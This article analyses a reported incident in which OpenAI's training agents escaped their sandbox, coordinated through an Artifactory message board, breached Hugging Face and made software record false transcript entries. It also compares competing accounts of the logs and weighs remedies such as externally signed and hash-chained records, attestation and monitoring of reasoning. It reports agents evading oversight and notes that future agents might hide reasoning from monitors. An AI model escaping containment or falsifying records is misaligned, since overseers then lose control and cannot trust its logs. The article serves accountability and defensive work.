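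OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July. On 19 July, agents broke out of an Artifactory container and moved through OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators saw no transcripts from that break-in, although it may have given agents new ways to alter records. In *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express), Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, argues that this compromise is probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

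Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and some of it was wrong. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately.

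Hugging Face analysed its logs with GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer that it could run on its own machines. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. Using a different model reduces the risk that the analyst shares the attackers' biases, though GLM-5.2 can still make mistakes.

### Did false entries reach OpenAI's logs?

OpenAI and the outside investigators appear to disagree about whether agents altered the records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write, "Agents used this to alter outputs in our actual transcripts."

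Both statements could be correct if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. OpenAI's statement may also refer to a different group of attempts, because it comes from a discussion of cheating in both training and evaluations. But the investigators believed that a grader that checked for cheating would probably have used transcripts like theirs. If OpenAI's monitors also use such transcripts, OpenAI's statement is wrong about at least 96 transcripts.

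The two reports agree more closely on the narrower question of whether agents changed earlier entries in their real transcripts. The investigators found no agent that had succeeded. Some agents edited log files they could reach, but a separate mechanism had written the transcripts. Keeping the main record out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have protected its past entries, even though agents could still make the software record something false.

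The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their assignment. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying which record its monitors read and comparing that record with the 96 transcripts.

### Three proposed remedies

A critic of the two reports points out that some of the agents protected their messages better than OpenAI protected its transcripts. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published signing keys and signed a total of 429 messages, under 1% of the messages on the board. The critic asks developers for signatures made outside the agent's reach, chained and timestamped records that survive resets, and remote attestation.

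The component that carries out a tool call could sign a record of it with a key that the agent never holds. During the incident, agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so the signer would have to run outside that machine. It would also need its own evidence of what happened, or it would sign the false entries. An independent record of the commands that ran would have done more to resolve the doubts about the 7%.

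**Chained and timestamped records.** The investigators would not have needed estimates if every action had a reliable timestamp, which doesn't require cryptography. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, so at least some of the data existed. A hash chain stored outside the agents' machines would also have revealed gaps left by resets, and a separate copy of the entries could have filled them.

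But a chain for each transcript would not have shown whether OpenAI had supplied all the relevant ones. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and handed over about 1,300 transcripts. To check the selection, the investigators would have needed a list of every run and its log head, placed outside OpenAI's control before the incident came to light. They could then have asked OpenAI to search the transcripts of all the listed runs while they watched.

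**Remote attestation** could have confirmed which recorder, and perhaps which model, a machine had loaded. Without it, the investigators had to rely on transcripts and OpenAI's statements to identify the models. But attestation does not detect unknown flaws in genuine software, which the agents exploited, so it would have done little to resolve the main doubts about these records.

| Open question | Would the proposals have answered it? |
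|---|---|
| Did each tool call happen as recorded? | Only if the signer had observed the call independently |
| When did each action happen? | Yes, with reliable timestamps |
| What did the resets erase? | Yes, if a copy of the entries was stored elsewhere |
| Did OpenAI edit transcripts before sharing them? | Yes, if an outsider held earlier log heads |
| Did OpenAI share every relevant transcript? | Only with an outside list of all runs |
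| Did agents delete messages from the board? | Only if a separate system had logged every change to Artifactory |
| Did the AI analysts read the records correctly? | No |

Hugging Face's evidence confirms important parts of the attack, so the critic's further claim that nobody can now verify what happened goes too far for the attack itself. The claim is fairer about events inside OpenAI, for which outsiders have no comparable second record.

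### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's plan of action focuses on detecting problems sooner. The company is introducing a common baseline of monitoring for accounts, networks and administrative actions in its research systems, and adding sensors to individual machines. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The plan does not include signed or hash-chained transcripts, or log heads held by outsiders.

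More monitoring could still improve the evidence. A sensor outside an agent's machine can act as a second writer if it keeps its own log. Records of agents' reasoning may also help, because the agents in this incident tried to falsify records of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning. Future agents may be more careful, especially if they learn that monitors read their reasoning.

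Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. When OpenAI replayed the recorded incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system with knowledge of the incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. In September, however, the system flagged a new escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

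An alert also has to lead to action. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. OpenAI's staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators could make its records easier to check. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators may receive access to monitoring systems, source code and training data, depending on what they need. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

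ITPro also reports that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. If the court orders OpenAI to produce the July transcripts, it may want to check whether they are the same files METR and Redwood read in August. It could do so with a hash of those files made in August and stored outside OpenAI.
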